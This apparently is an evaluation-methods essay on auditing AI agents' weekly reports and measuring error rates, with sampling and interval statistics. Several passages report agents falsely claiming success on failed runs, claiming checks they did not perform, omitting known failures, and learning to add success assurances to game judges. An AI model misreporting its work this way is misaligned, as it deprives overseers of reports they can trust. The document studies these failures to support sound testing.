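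The 36% figure also combines very different rates. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The rate was 45 to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the system independently. That may have discouraged false claims, but it's hard to be sure from only one such setting.

Advani also reports a rate of 75.8% for agents using personal apps such as email and shopping. This figure deserves more caution because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and covers only failed runs in which the agent gave an explicit verdict.

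Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, published enough detail in September to calculate both rates. Their agents wrote programs to control a simulated robot, so the tasks are far from invoices, but a hidden verifier checked every result:

| Agent | Failed runs in which it claimed success | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex harness | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 57 (5%) |
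| Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | 13 of 38 (34%) | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code harness | 11 of 41 (27%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |

Among failed runs in which it gave a verdict, Claude Opus 5 claimed success 48% of the time in both harnesses. It looks more honest in the Claude Code harness in the middle column only because 18 of its 41 failed runs there reached a limit on time or tool calls before it gave a verdict. Testers should therefore count missing reports separately, or a tight time limit will make an agent look more truthful.

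### Mistakes, contradictions and intent

An agent can make a false claim in good faith. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, October 2026) describes an archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. For a search with 4,772 matches, the output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that saw only this text could not know that more documents matched.

Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same search results worded in two ways. When the output left out the limit on the number of results, the agents mistook the number returned for the total in 62% of answers. When it included both the limit and the true total, they never did. The fault was in the tool, so replacing the agent would not have fixed it.

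Clearer wording didn't always help. When a user asked for the number of a scanned page and the output contained only a document number, the agents made unsupported claims in 94% of answers, even when that number was labelled as a document number.

For each false claim, the tester should therefore find out what evidence the agent had seen. The agent may have had no sign that anything was wrong, no evidence either way, or evidence that contradicted the claim. In AgentSWE, Qwen3.6 clearly had contradicting evidence when it described its web-research product as complete and validated, with every citation resolving. One round earlier, it had received scores of 5 out of 100 on both examples and feedback that no citations matched.

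Even a contradiction like this doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. It may have lost track of the feedback during a long session. Tang, Chen and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in 48% of cases of misreporting. Advani examined Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning and found that the model tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. That looks more like wishful thinking than a plan to mislead, although written reasoning doesn't fully show what a model is doing.

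The data do support the weaker conclusion that the errors often lean towards claiming success. The three agents in the robot table wrongly claimed success in 27 of 99 failed runs, but wrongly claimed failure in only two of 126 successful ones. Random slips would not produce such a lopsided result. Training could produce it without any intent by the model, for example if it rewarded answers that sounded finished more than honest ones. Tang, Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but their data can't test it. The lean isn't universal, as GPT-6 Astra's cautious progress tags show.

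To learn about intent, a tester would have to vary what the agent gains from a false report while keeping the evidence the same. The company can decide whether to rely on the reports without knowing the agent's intent. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that a tester can identify it from the log without judging the agent's motives.

### Auditing the weekly report

The tester begins the audit before the agent writes anything, by planting several failures that a good report should mention and writing down what an adequate mention would include. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model could find each of their planted defects when given the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it. The same check makes sense here, because it would be unfair to blame an agent for omitting a failure that was impossible to detect.

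When the report arrives, the tester saves it along with copies of the database and logs, because later changes could make a true claim look false. The tester then lists every claim that a record could confirm or refute. Claims that are too vague to check, such as "The service is running well," go on a separate list.

For each checkable claim, the tester decides which record would settle it and gets that record from a source the agent can't edit. The record must cover the same version of the program and the same period as the claim. The tester then marks the claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or impossible to resolve.

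The tester also has to check whether the report mentions the planted failures and any others in the logs. If a failure is missing, the fault lies in the agent's reporting if the agent had seen it, and in the monitoring if the agent never noticed it.

Suppose the agent writes that the service entered all 2,300 invoices received that week, that it repaired a login failure on Tuesday and recovered the missed invoices, and that it compared 50 entries with the originals and found no errors. The audit might look like this:

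| Claim or event | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| All invoices received were entered | The mail server shows 2,312 invoices, of which 12 arrived as links | False, but the agent had seen no sign of the missing 12 |
| The login works again | A new test invoice reaches the database | Supported |
| The missed invoices were recovered | All of Tuesday's invoices are in the database | Supported |
| The agent compared 50 entries with the originals | The command log shows that it opened nine originals | False, and contradicted by the agent's own log |
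| The service entered 30 invoices twice on Thursday | The agent's log shows that it found and deleted the duplicates | Left out, although the agent knew |

Two of the four claims are false. The tester should give the number of false claims that could affect a decision, and the share of planted failures that the agent's report mentions. The 50% rate of false claims would be a poor summary, because an agent could lower it by adding trivial true statements, such as the time it started work on Monday.

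Tests should also score unnecessary warnings. An agent that writes "some invoices may be missing" every week will never be wrong, but the accounts department will soon stop reading its reports. Yang, He and colleagues suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one with too many reservations. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate one should get the highest score for the report.

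A language model can do much of the matching. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector from GPT-6 Astra. The detector receives a report and the log of the preceding work, picks out the report's claims, and checks them for the kinds of error in the researchers' classification. It then gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

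The published rates imply that the detector caught 421 of 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms on 1,872 sound ones. The simple question caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms. The paper's headline score of 93% averages performance on both kinds of claim, but a client would care more about the 63 unfaithful claims the detector missed. The researchers also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

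Advani got much worse results when he asked language models to judge whether an agent had completed its task. No set-up scored above 0.65 (0.5 is chance) at telling false claims of success from real successes, even when the judge had the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the judges. His judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from checking claims one by one.

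### Does requiring evidence only make reports look better?

If the company demands evidence for every claim, the agent might just produce more convincing false reports. For example, the agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository could have attached 225 genuine test results.

Checkers who see only the agent's evidence can make the same mistake as the agent. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had given after seeing incomplete tool output, and had two language models judge each one. When the judges saw only the same output, they accepted the answers in 88 of 92 judgments. Asking whether the answer was correct, instead of whether the output supported it, made no difference (90 of 92). Adding the missing facts without changing the question reduced acceptance to 56. With both changes, the judges rejected every answer. (All the answers were false, so a judge that rejected everything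 would have done equally well.)

Training against a checker could make the problem worse. Yang, He and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from the judges without making it more accurate.

The objection is therefore largely right about evidence the agent chooses, but much weaker when the tester collects the evidence. For example, an agent can decide which test results to attach, but it can't change how many emails the mail server received if it has no permission to edit the server's records.

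Attached evidence is still useful because it makes an agent's report quicker to check. If the agent that wrote "All clean" had included the line it relied on, a careful reader could have seen that the line showed only that a check had completed. Yang, He and colleagues recommend that reports include such evidence, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps readers make better decisions.

The company could test this itself. The agent would write two reports about each of several weeks, one in its usual style and one with evidence for every claim. The tester would audit both, and accounts clerks who hadn't seen the audit would mark which claims they would act on. If requiring evidence didn't reduce the number of false claims but led the clerks to accept more of them, the company would be better off without the requirement.

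## How is the error rate on real inputs measured?

If the agent states in its weekly report that the invoice service is 99% accurate, an auditor can trace the figure to the 100 invoices behind it, but can't use the audit to estimate how many of next month's 10,000 invoices the service will get wrong. For that, someone has to draw a sample of real invoices, work out the right answer for each and count the service's mistakes.

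An error rate is defined for a particular system, population of inputs, period and meaning of "error". *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company choosing a customer-support assistant. The company would accept a particular version of the assistant only if it could be 95% confident that, for its own mix of customers, fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure. Each conversation counts as one attempt, so if the assistant gives nine good answers and then falsely says it has settled the dispute, the whole conversation counts as a failure.

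For the invoice service, the tester might count an error whenever an invoice arrives between January and March and the current version stores a wrong supplier, amount or due date, or stores nothing. To include invoices that the service missed, the tester has to sample from the mail server, because those invoices have no row in the database. The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per invoice or per field. If every wrong invoice has one wrong field out of three, the rate per field is a third of the rate per invoice, and the agent could truthfully report either.

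The definition also has to cover invoices that the service declines to process and passes to a clerk. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models adapted to follow instructions answered correctly more often, but they avoided fewer questions and more often gave wrong answers that seemed plausible. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the client counts a refusal.

### The operational profile

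Much of the method comes from John Musa, who worked on software reliability at AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) tells testers to choose test cases in proportion to the operational profile, so that common inputs make up most of the test. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) proposes dividing development effort between a system's functions in the same way. In an example profile from Musa (1999), 18% of a telephone service's operations are answered voice calls to someone without a pager, 17% are unanswered calls of the same kind, and 15% are faxes.

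The number of faults a tester finds is a poor guide to the error rate, because a fault does harm only when an input triggers it, and some faults are triggered far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

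Development examples like the agent's 100 invoices usually give an error rate that is too low, partly because of overfitting and partly because a company probably hands over its tidier examples first. Hand-picked hard cases give a rate that is too high, because testers choose them for being likely to fail. Zhao compares testing with hard cases to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres, and contrasts it with the driving test. Testers still need hard cases to find faults, but they can't treat the failure rate on those cases as the failure rate on ordinary invoices.

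A profile of someone else's usage can mislead just as badly. Zhao's *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions are nine-tenths of the easier kind would see about 87% right, and one with the opposite mix about 59%. The study had no real usage data, so it built its profiles from public benchmarks. The invoice company has real usage data in last year's mailbox.

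### Drawing the sample

The tester starts with the mail server's list of everything that arrived in the period and sorts the invoices into groups. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies operational profiles to teams of AI agents, advises using features that predict difficulty to form groups whose members are about equally difficult. The invoice example has only two groups, standard and unusual, but a real test might have separate groups for scans, credit notes and invoices from foreign suppliers.

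A random-number generator picks the invoices within each group. Taking them from the top of the inbox is easier, but it over-represents suppliers who invoice on that day of the month.

These held-out invoices can be used for only one measurement. Jarmak recommends using a held-out set only at a decision point the testers declared in advance, and recording each use. If developers use the failures to improve the system, the set becomes development data and they need a new one. So if the agent repairs the invoice service after reading a list of the service's mistakes, running the same invoices again will exaggerate the improvement.

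### Establishing the right answers

The people who label the sample should work from the original invoices without seeing what the service stored. They write down the supplier, amount and due date, and a program compares their answers with the stored ones. A clerk who sees a plausible answer first may accept it without checking. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions.

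Clerks also make mistakes. If a clerk misreads 1% of standard invoices and the service misreads a different 1%, about 2% of the answers will differ, and the service's measured error rate will be about twice its true rate. A second clerk should therefore label a random part of the sample, perhaps a fifth, without seeing the first clerk's work. When the service and the label differ, a third person can check the original invoice without knowing which answer came from the service. The third person should also check some invoices where the service and the label agree, since both can misread 3 April as 4 March.

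Clerks sometimes disagree because the labeling rule is unclear. If an invoice shows two totals and two careful clerks choose different ones, the company has to decide which total it wants, and the clerks then relabel every invoice of that kind.

Raw agreement between labellers can be flattering when most items are fine. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail five, and split on the other ten. They agree on 90%, but two graders who each passed 90% of items at random would agree on 82%. A common measure called *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

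$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

Two graders who pass everything agree perfectly without having checked anything, and their kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Kappa is most useful for judgements such as how bad an error is. Musa and Ackerman sort failures into severity classes because some matter much more than others. For the invoice service, a wrong amount or the wrong supplier might count as serious, because it leads to a wrong payment. A wrong due date might be moderate, and a misspelled supplier name might be minor if it still points to the right account. The company should define the classes before anyone sees the results, or it may be tempted to call the common errors minor.

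A language model could label all 10,000 entries for less than it would cost to have the clerks label 600. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against ever running statistical tests directly on such labels. In his simulations of pass/fail scores, closer agreement between the model and people reduced the risk of a false finding but did not remove it. He recommends having people label a random part of the data and using the differences between their labels and the model's to correct the rest.

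Suppose the model marks 3.8% of the 10,000 entries as wrong. Clerks check 300 of the 10,000 entries at random and find seven errors (2.3%), where the model had marked 12 (4.0%). The model's rate was 1.7 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 3.8% − 1.7%, or 2.1%. The full method, *prediction-powered inference*, also sets the weight given to the model's labels. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, the labels are worth using if their squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, at which point they help about as much as 50% more human labels would. Below 0.2, the model is too poor to use. The correction only works if the entries are chosen at random, so clerks can't just check the ones that look odd.

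### From two samples to one rate

Suppose that the tester draws 300 standard invoices and 300 unusual ones, and finds three errors among the standard invoices and 45 among the unusual:

| Group | Share of all invoices | Errors in sample | Error rate | Expected errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 3 of 300 | 1% | 90 |
| Unusual | 10% | 45 of 300 | 15% | 150 |
| All | 100% | | 2.4% | 240 |

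The overall rate weights each group by its share of real use:

$$\hat{e} = 0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 2.4\%.$$

Pooling the two samples would give the wrong error rate, because unusual invoices make up half of the pooled sample but only a tenth of the company's invoices. The pooled rate would be 48 errors in 600, or 8%, and the forecast would be 800 errors a month.

If $w_g$ is the share of group $g$, $\hat{p}_g$ its error rate in the sample and $n_g$ the number of invoices sampled, the usual 95% margin is

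$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{\hat{p}_g(1-\hat{p}_g)}{n_g}},$$

which here is about 1.1 percentage points. The error rate is therefore somewhere around 1.3% to 3.5%, or 130 to 350 invoices a month.

The estimate of 240 errors a month is more than twice what the agent's 99% accuracy figure implied. The agent may still have counted correctly, because the service gets 99% of standard invoices right.

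Testing as many unusual invoices as standard ones mainly improves the estimate of the error rate on unusual invoices. A sample matching their shares in use, with 540 standard and 60 unusual invoices, would have had a margin of error of about 1.2 points overall instead of 1.1, but nine points for unusual invoices instead of four. The company needs the error rate on unusual invoices if it is deciding whether to send them all to a clerk.

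The weights can also be wrong. If the company got its 10% by sorting 200 past invoices and finding 20 unusual ones, the true share could be from about 7% to 15%. That alone would put the overall error rate between 1.9% and 3.1%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* includes this uncertainty in its final claim. Here it would be simpler to reduce the uncertainty by sorting more invoices, which takes much less work than labelling them. The mix of invoices may also change after the test, which is one reason to keep measuring once the service is live.

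### Intervals for small counts

The margin above relies on an approximation that is poor when errors are rare. The standard formula for one group, which statisticians call the *Wald* interval, is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

The margin-of-error formula estimates uncertainty from the observed error rate. If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the service is certain to make no errors.

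The *Wilson* interval avoids this by asking which true rates could plausibly have produced the result, and working out the spread separately for each candidate rate. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of an approximation. Its upper limit for three errors in 300 is the error rate at which a sample of that size would have a 2.5% chance of containing three errors or fewer.

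| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 errors in 300 | 11.0% to 19.0% | 11.4% to 19.5% | 11.2% to 19.6% |
| 3 errors in 300 | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1 error in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| No errors in 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |

The third row is the agent's own result. Even if its 100 invoices had been a random sample, one error would have been compatible with a true error rate of 5%, so the evidence for the claim of 99% accuracy was weak.

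Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations of three to 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald formula for large samples. With 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method performed well. The researchers consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide, and found that the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, gave intervals that were too narrow. Arawjo also advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items.

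Recommendations differ somewhat on which of the better methods to use. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage fell to 89% in one extreme case, with a sample of 11. It recommends the closely related Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%, but accepts all three alternatives to Wald as reasonable. The choice hardly matters for the invoice service, because Wilson and Clopper–Pearson both give an upper limit of 2.9% for standard invoices.

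The 1.1-point margin on the overall rate comes from the Wald formula, which is unreliable here because only three errors determine the estimate for 90% of the invoices. Combining the two groups' Wilson intervals instead gives roughly 1.7% to 4.2%, or 170 to 420 errors a month. Each limit's distance from the overall estimate is the square root of the sum of the groups' squared, weighted distances. The interval extends further upwards because a different sample could easily have contained seven or eight errors instead of three. A company that budgets for the cost of errors should use this wider range.

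### What no errors in 300 allows

If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This is the *rule of three*. No errors in 300 inputs still allows a rate of about 1%. The table's limits for the same result are slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side. The Wilson limit with no errors simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives this behaviour as a reason for using Wilson intervals when many observed rates are close to zero.

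The rule is most useful for serious errors, which a sample may well not contain. Suppose the clerks classify the 48 errors like this:

| Severity | Standard (of 300) | Unusual (of 300) | Expected a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| Moderate | 1 | 18 | 90 |
| Minor | 2 | 15 | 110 |

The estimate of 40 serious errors a month comes entirely from unusual invoices. The 300 standard invoices had no serious errors, but the true rate among standard invoices could still be 1%, which would add 90 a month. The company therefore can't yet tell whether to expect 40 wrong payments a month or more than 100, and checking more unusual invoices would do little to narrow that range. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one standard invoice in 1,000, it would have to check about 3,000 standard invoices and find no serious errors. Testing for much lower rates before release quickly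 becomes impractical.

All of this assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose the tester picks 30 suppliers and takes ten invoices from each, and that the service reads a given supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The 300 invoices then provide only 30 independent tests of how well the service reads layouts, and finding no errors is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. Zhao similarly notes that 2,000 related responses from language models can carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

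Drawing individual invoices at random from the whole month avoids the problem for that month's mix of suppliers. The problem returns if the company wants to know how the service will handle new suppliers.

### Checking only the doubtful invoices

Checking only the invoices that the service marks as doubtful doesn't give the overall error rate, though it is less tedious than labelling a random sample in which most invoices turn out to be right. Suppose the service marks 500 of the month's 10,000 invoices, and clerks check all 500 and find 120 errors. That is 24% of the marked invoices, which overstates the rate for the whole month because the service marked the hard ones. Dividing the 120 errors by all 10,000 invoices gives 1.2%, which leaves out any errors in the 9,500 that nobody checked.

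Any errors in those 9,500 unmarked invoices are silent errors. The tester has to estimate their number from a random sample of those invoices. If a sample of 300 contains four errors, the estimated error rate is about 1.3%, or about 127 silent errors in the 9,500. That brings the total to about 247, close to the 240 from the earlier method.

Complaints have the same bias as the service's own marks. Zhao notes that user feedback is selective. A supplier who was paid too little will write in, but one who was paid too much may not.

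A single accuracy figure doesn't help to judge the marking. If 2.5% of invoices are wrong, a service that never marked anything would be "right" about 97.5% of them. Two other measures describe what the clerks care about. *Precision* is the share of marked invoices that are really wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong invoices that the service marked:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{120}{500} = 24\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{120}{120+127} \approx 49\%.$$

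At 24% precision, clerks open about four invoices for every error they find, which may be acceptable, but 49% recall means that about half of the errors go into the accounts unnoticed.

The clerks know the precision exactly because they checked every marked invoice. The recall depends on four errors in a sample of 300. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 0.5% to 3.4%, so there could be about 50 to 320 silent errors, and recall could be between 27% and 71%. The company shouldn't use recall figures this uncertain to choose between two services.

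When errors are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure the detection rate precisely. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would typically contain two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, missing one changes the rate by only 2.5 points, but the tester has to know where to find defects and must then reweight the results. An invoice tester doesn't know in advance which entries are wrong. One option is to plant errors, as in mutation testing.

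### A measured case: robot programs that an agent wrote

The invoice service is a made-up example, but researchers have measured the error rate of real systems that an agent built and that then ran without the agent. In *ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs to control a pair of robot arms for eight tasks, such as plugging in a charger and packing shoes into a box. The agent could try its program on the real robot, ask a person to guide the arms through the movement, or build a simulation. People could reset the scene for its trials at most ten times per task.

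The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times. The program still used the cameras, but no model or person chose its actions. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%:

| Task | Successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| Inserting a charger | 30 |
| Plating chicken pieces | 29 |
| Nesting cups | 28 |
| Turning a parcel | 28 |
| Uncapping a bottle | 27 |
| Putting flowers in a vase | 27 |
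| Packing shoes | 27 |
| Packing bread | 25 |

This is a much better measurement than a video of one success, because the test trials were separate from development, nobody changed the programs between trials, and the researchers give the count for every task. With only 30 trials, though, the bread program's 25 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 66% to 93%, and by the rule of three the charger program could still fail as often as one time in ten.

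The 240 trials are not independent tasks, so the Wilson interval calculated by treating them that way, 88% to 95% for the overall rate, does not apply to the next job the robot gets. Another 1,000 trials of the charger program, for example, would provide no evidence about whether the agent can write a program for folding towels.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it allows for which questions happened to be in the test. Treating each robot task's rate as one observation gives an interval of 88% to 96%, which is hardly any wider because the eight rates differ by no more than chance would produce in samples of 30. This is limited reassurance, because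 the calculation assumes that the tasks are a random draw from the jobs people might want done, and the researchers chose them. The interval is also rough because there are only eight groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard correction for grouped questions still failed in small samples.

*ACE-CaP-0* includes another experiment that shows how much grouping trials by program can change the margin of error. Before the final method was chosen, the agent wrote one charger program under each of six set-ups, and each program was run 30 times. The programs succeeded 0, 16, 18, 22, 26 and 30 times, for a total of 112 successes in 180 trials, or 62%. The margin is about seven points if the trials are treated as independent, but about 37 points if the six programs are treated as the observations. The average has little meaning because the set-ups differed on purpose, but the smaller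 margin would have hidden nearly all of the variation between programs.

The program that always failed shows why simulated inputs need to be realistic. The agent had refined it in a simulation where the images were cleaner than those from the real cameras and the depth sensor had no blind spots at close range. On the real robot, the program couldn't grasp the plug.

The program that succeeded 30 times seems to be the one in the final table, since both have the same success count and development cost. If so, the researchers chose their method partly because of a result they then counted in the total. Without the charger, the total is 191 successes in 210 trials, or 91%, so the effect is small.

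The 92.1% also weights every task equally, because each had 30 trials. In a bakery where half of the robot's work is packing bread, the same programs would succeed about 88% of the time. Each figure describes one program from one development run, and the researchers say that consistency across independent development runs "remains to be established".

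## How many separate builds and runs are needed?

A tester learns little about the agent's next build of the invoice service from testing one build, no matter how many invoices they run through it. The number of builds the tester needs depends mainly on how much the builds differ.

### More invoices or more builds

Suppose that the agent's builds get 5% of invoices wrong on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4 percentage points. One build might have an error rate of 2% and the next 9%. If a tester makes $b$ builds and checks $n$ different, randomly chosen invoices on each, the variance of the estimated mean error rate is

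$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat e)=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{b}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{bn}.$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between builds. The variance within a build, $\sigma_W^2$, comes from the luck of which invoices are in the sample. In the example, $\sigma_B^2$ is 0.04², or 0.0016, and $\sigma_W^2$ is 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.0016, or about 0.046. The square root of the total variance is the standard error:

| Builds | Invoices per build | Standard error |
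|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.4 points |
| 30 | 100 | 0.8 points |

The top two designs use the same number of invoices, but using ten builds cuts the standard error by two thirds. With one build, the standard error can't fall below 4 points however many invoices are used, because $n$ appears only in the second term.

A tester who makes only one build won't see this uncertainty. If the service gets 500 of the 10,000 invoices wrong, the usual formula for a single system gives an error rate of 5%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. That range is correct for this service but would be badly wrong as a forecast for the agent's next build.

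### Intervals that allow for differences between builds

Suppose the tester makes ten builds, checks 1,000 invoices on each, and finds error rates of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 14%. The mean is 5%. Treating the 10,000 invoices as independent gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 5.4%, which is far too narrow because invoices that go through the same build share its mistakes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for grouped data like this:

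$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if build $c$ gets invoice $i$ wrong and 0 if not, $\bar s$ is the overall error rate and $N$ is the total number of invoices. The formula adds the deviations within each build before squaring them, so errors that bunch in one build increase the result. Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, was about three times the ordinary one.

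When every build handles the same number of invoices, the tester can get nearly the same answer by treating the ten error rates as ten observations, as with the robot programs. Their standard deviation is 4.1 points, so the standard error is 4.1/√10, or 1.3 points. With so few observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval should be 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of 2.1% to 7.9%.

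Even this interval can fail if bad builds are rare. In the earlier example, where one build in ten misreads dates and the rest get 1% of invoices wrong, the mean error rate is about 4.5%. There is a 35% chance that all ten builds are good, in which case the tester would report an error rate of about 1% with a very narrow interval. The tester needs 29 builds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad build.

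### How much repeated builds differ

The 4 points in the example are invented, and there is little published evidence on the real figure. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compares programs that different agents wrote from one specification, but it has only one program for each combination of model, harness and programming language.

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (July 2026) comes closer. Claude Opus 4.6 built the same application seven times, and the builds scored 38 to 42 out of 42 on its functions. The amount of code controlling the application's appearance varied about fifteenfold, with no clear relation to the score. Six builds by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39 to 42 at one effort setting, and six more at a higher setting all scored 42. Six perfect builds are encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent with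 faults in 39% of its builds would still produce six perfect ones in a row about 5% of the time.

Separate builds can also make the same mistake. For *AfterVibe* (2026), an agent worked from each of 72 specifications three times. Pairs of attempts that both failed were about as similar to each other as the average pair. *AfterVibe* takes this as a sign that gaps in a specification lead separate attempts to the same wrong solution, though the evidence is weak because the differences in similarity were small. Still, if the invoice brief doesn't say whether to store the amount before or after tax, ten builds could easily all choose the wrong one, so agreement between builds doesn't prove that they are right.

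In *SWE-NFI* (2026), agents tried to improve existing programs without changing what the programs do, and the total improvement varied little over five repetitions. However, a total over many tasks can stay the same while results on individual tasks change.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 ten times on each of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The overall score was 63.5%, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points between runs. But they estimate that in five attempts the model would solve 76.2% of the tasks at least once and only 49.1% every time. So on about 27% of the tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures.

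### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

If the runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. An invoice agent that handled each incident correctly 90% of the time would therefore probably mishandle at least one of eight.

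The tester doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $m$ runs succeeded, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. Suppose that two of three runs succeeded. There are three ways to pick two runs, and both succeeded in only one of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/3. Squaring the observed success rate would give 4/9, which is too high on average. The standard estimate can't go beyond the number of runs, so three runs per task don't give an estimate of pass^8.

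For a whole test, the tester calculates the measure for each task and then averages the results. Raising the average success rate to the power $k$ gives the wrong pass^k unless every task is equally hard. Suppose that an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the others. Its average success rate is 90%, but its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸, which is 58%, rather than 0.9⁸, which is 43%. The true figure is higher because the agent passes the easy tasks every time, however many times it runs them. Calculating pass@k from the average success rate gives too high a figure, because extra attempts don't change the result on tasks that the agent always passes or always fails.

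### Twenty attempts at each of 507 tasks

The size of this effect is clear in Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, who tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench. Its 507 tasks simulate office work such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a program. Every model attempted every task 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the company's records. A program compared the final records with the correct ones, so a run failed if the agent changed too little, too much or the wrong thing. These are four of the results from the autumn 2026 version:

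| Model | Average success | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 tasks (79%) | 241 tasks (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 tasks (91%) | 128 tasks (25%) |
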